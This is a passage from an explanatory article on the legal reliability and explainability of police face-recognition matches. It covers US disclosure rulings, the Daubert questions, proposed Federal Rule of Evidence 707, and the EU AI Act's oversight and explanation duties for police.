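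Losing the source code may hurt the defence less than it seems. Miles's own lawyer told the justices that he didn't know whether it would help him, and source code alone would not show what the numbers in an embedding represent. Another of the thirteen items that Arteaga's lawyers asked for was a list of the facial measurements that the software uses and the weight of each. The appeals court also described software that measures distances between features. If the NYPD used a modern neural network, no such list exists.

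None of the thirteen items would have let the defence run the software on photographs of other men, which might have been more useful than reading the code.

Disclosure also depends on the defense knowing that a face-recognition search took place. Arteaga's lawyers made their request after learning of the search in his case, but the court papers supporting the warrants against Osorio and Tolbert did not mention one.

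### The Daubert questions

If prosecutors do offer a match as evidence, the judge has to decide whether it is reliable enough for a jury. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested questions that federal judges can ask about scientific evidence:

- Can people test the method, and has anyone done so?
- Have other scientists reviewed it, usually through publication?
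- How often does it give the wrong answer?
- Do any standards control how people use it?
- Do scientists in the field generally accept it?

Many states use similar tests, but others keep the older *Frye* test, which depends mainly on whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts the method. The Washington judge in *State v. Puloka* excluded the enhanced video partly because the enhancement method lacked that acceptance.

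The *Daubert* questions do not cover why a method gave a particular answer, so an expert could in principle present a face match from an opaque network by citing independent tests, a known error rate and a written procedure. Durán and colleagues defend a similar position.

The expert would still have to connect those tests to the case. Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert witnesses, requires experts to use a reliable method and apply it reliably to the facts. A low error rate on mugshots is weak evidence of accuracy on a blurred street image, so a match could fail this requirement even if the software ranked first in NIST's benchmark.

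### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers expert witnesses, so it might not apply if a prosecutor presents a match through an employee who only ran the search. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, uses this example in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The employee "pressed the button" but doesn't know how the system works, so the defense can't usefully cross-examine them.

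The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would hold machine output to the standards of Rule 702 when no expert witness presents it. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, but others, including the ACLU, said prosecutors were already using AI results without experts.

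A revised draft from May 2026 would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying note gives the clearest official answer so far on whether a court needs an explanation of the result or only proof that the system is reliable. According to the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached a result, the judge should usually find that its method has not been shown to be reliable. The party offering the evidence can overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and show, for example through validation studies, that it seldom makes mistakes.

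The draft therefore treats the lack of an explanation as a reason for suspicion, which good test results can remove. According to the note, judges should ask whether the training data represents the population involved in the case and whether anyone has validated the system under similar conditions. For face recognition, these questions concern the differences NIST measured between demographic groups and the gap between mugshots and street-camera images. Judges should also ask whether independent evaluators and the opposing side can get access to the system, which the court in *Arteaga* did not order.

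The note's account of the technology is less accurate. It attributes unexplainable results to machines that have learned to program themselves, but that is not why face-recognition networks are hard to explain.

Rule 707 is still a draft at the end of 2026. The committee decided in May not to move it forward, and the revised version would need another round of public comment. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, by LCJ, a group that campaigns on civil litigation rules, refers to a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Any version is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

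Even then, the rule would apply only to evidence offered at trial. Trial evidence is probably the least common use of face recognition, but it would face the strictest test of reliability. Prosecutors in *Arteaga* and *Miles* did not plan to offer the match, so the rule would not have affected either search.

### European duties from December 2027

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on police that apply before a case reaches court. It classifies remote facial identification systems as high-risk, including those that search recorded images. Four of its provisions are relevant to unexplained matches.

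| Provision | Duty | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(c) | People who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly | Applies as far as appropriate and proportionate |
| Article 14(5) | At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it | EU or national law can exempt police where it considers the duty disproportionate |
| Article 26(10) | Police may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a retrospective match | Does not forbid decisions based partly on the match |
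| Article 86 | A person whom such a decision seriously affects can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | EU or national law can restrict the right |

Having two people confirm a match will help only if they judge independently, because the experiment by Howard and colleagues suggests that a colleague's verdict can sway the second officer as much as the software's can. Two officers who work separately can still both accept a convincing lookalike.

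Article 26(10) resembles Meredith's rule in Osorio's case, and the word "solely" leaves the same gap. A police force could argue that an arrest also relied on a line-up, even if the search first identified the suspect. For some searches, the article also requires authorisation from a judicial authority, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and subject to judicial review. Police do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a possible suspect based on verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Many searches with a crime-scene image would fall under that exception.

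Zocholl and colleagues cite a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, in a case about credit scores, to argue that the law treats an AI suggestion as an automated decision when human input is minimal. By that reasoning, a decision based on a face-recognition match would still be automated if the officer approved every top candidate.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal right to an explanation, but it covers the decision as a whole. A police force might comply by telling an arrested man that software selected his custody photograph, two officers confirmed the match, and a witness then identified him. This would help him more than a heat map, because he could challenge each step. He would still need the probe image and the other candidates to challenge the software's selection well.

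The Act does not prescribe a technical method for explaining the output, and choosing one would be difficult. Zocholl and colleagues applied four methods to a classifier's result for the same image, and the heat maps differed significantly. A police force free to choose among such methods could pick the most persuasive map, and the person arrested would have no easy way to tell whether it accurately reflected how the classifier reached its result.

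Most of this is not yet in force for police. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until then, European police must follow an older directive on police data, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.
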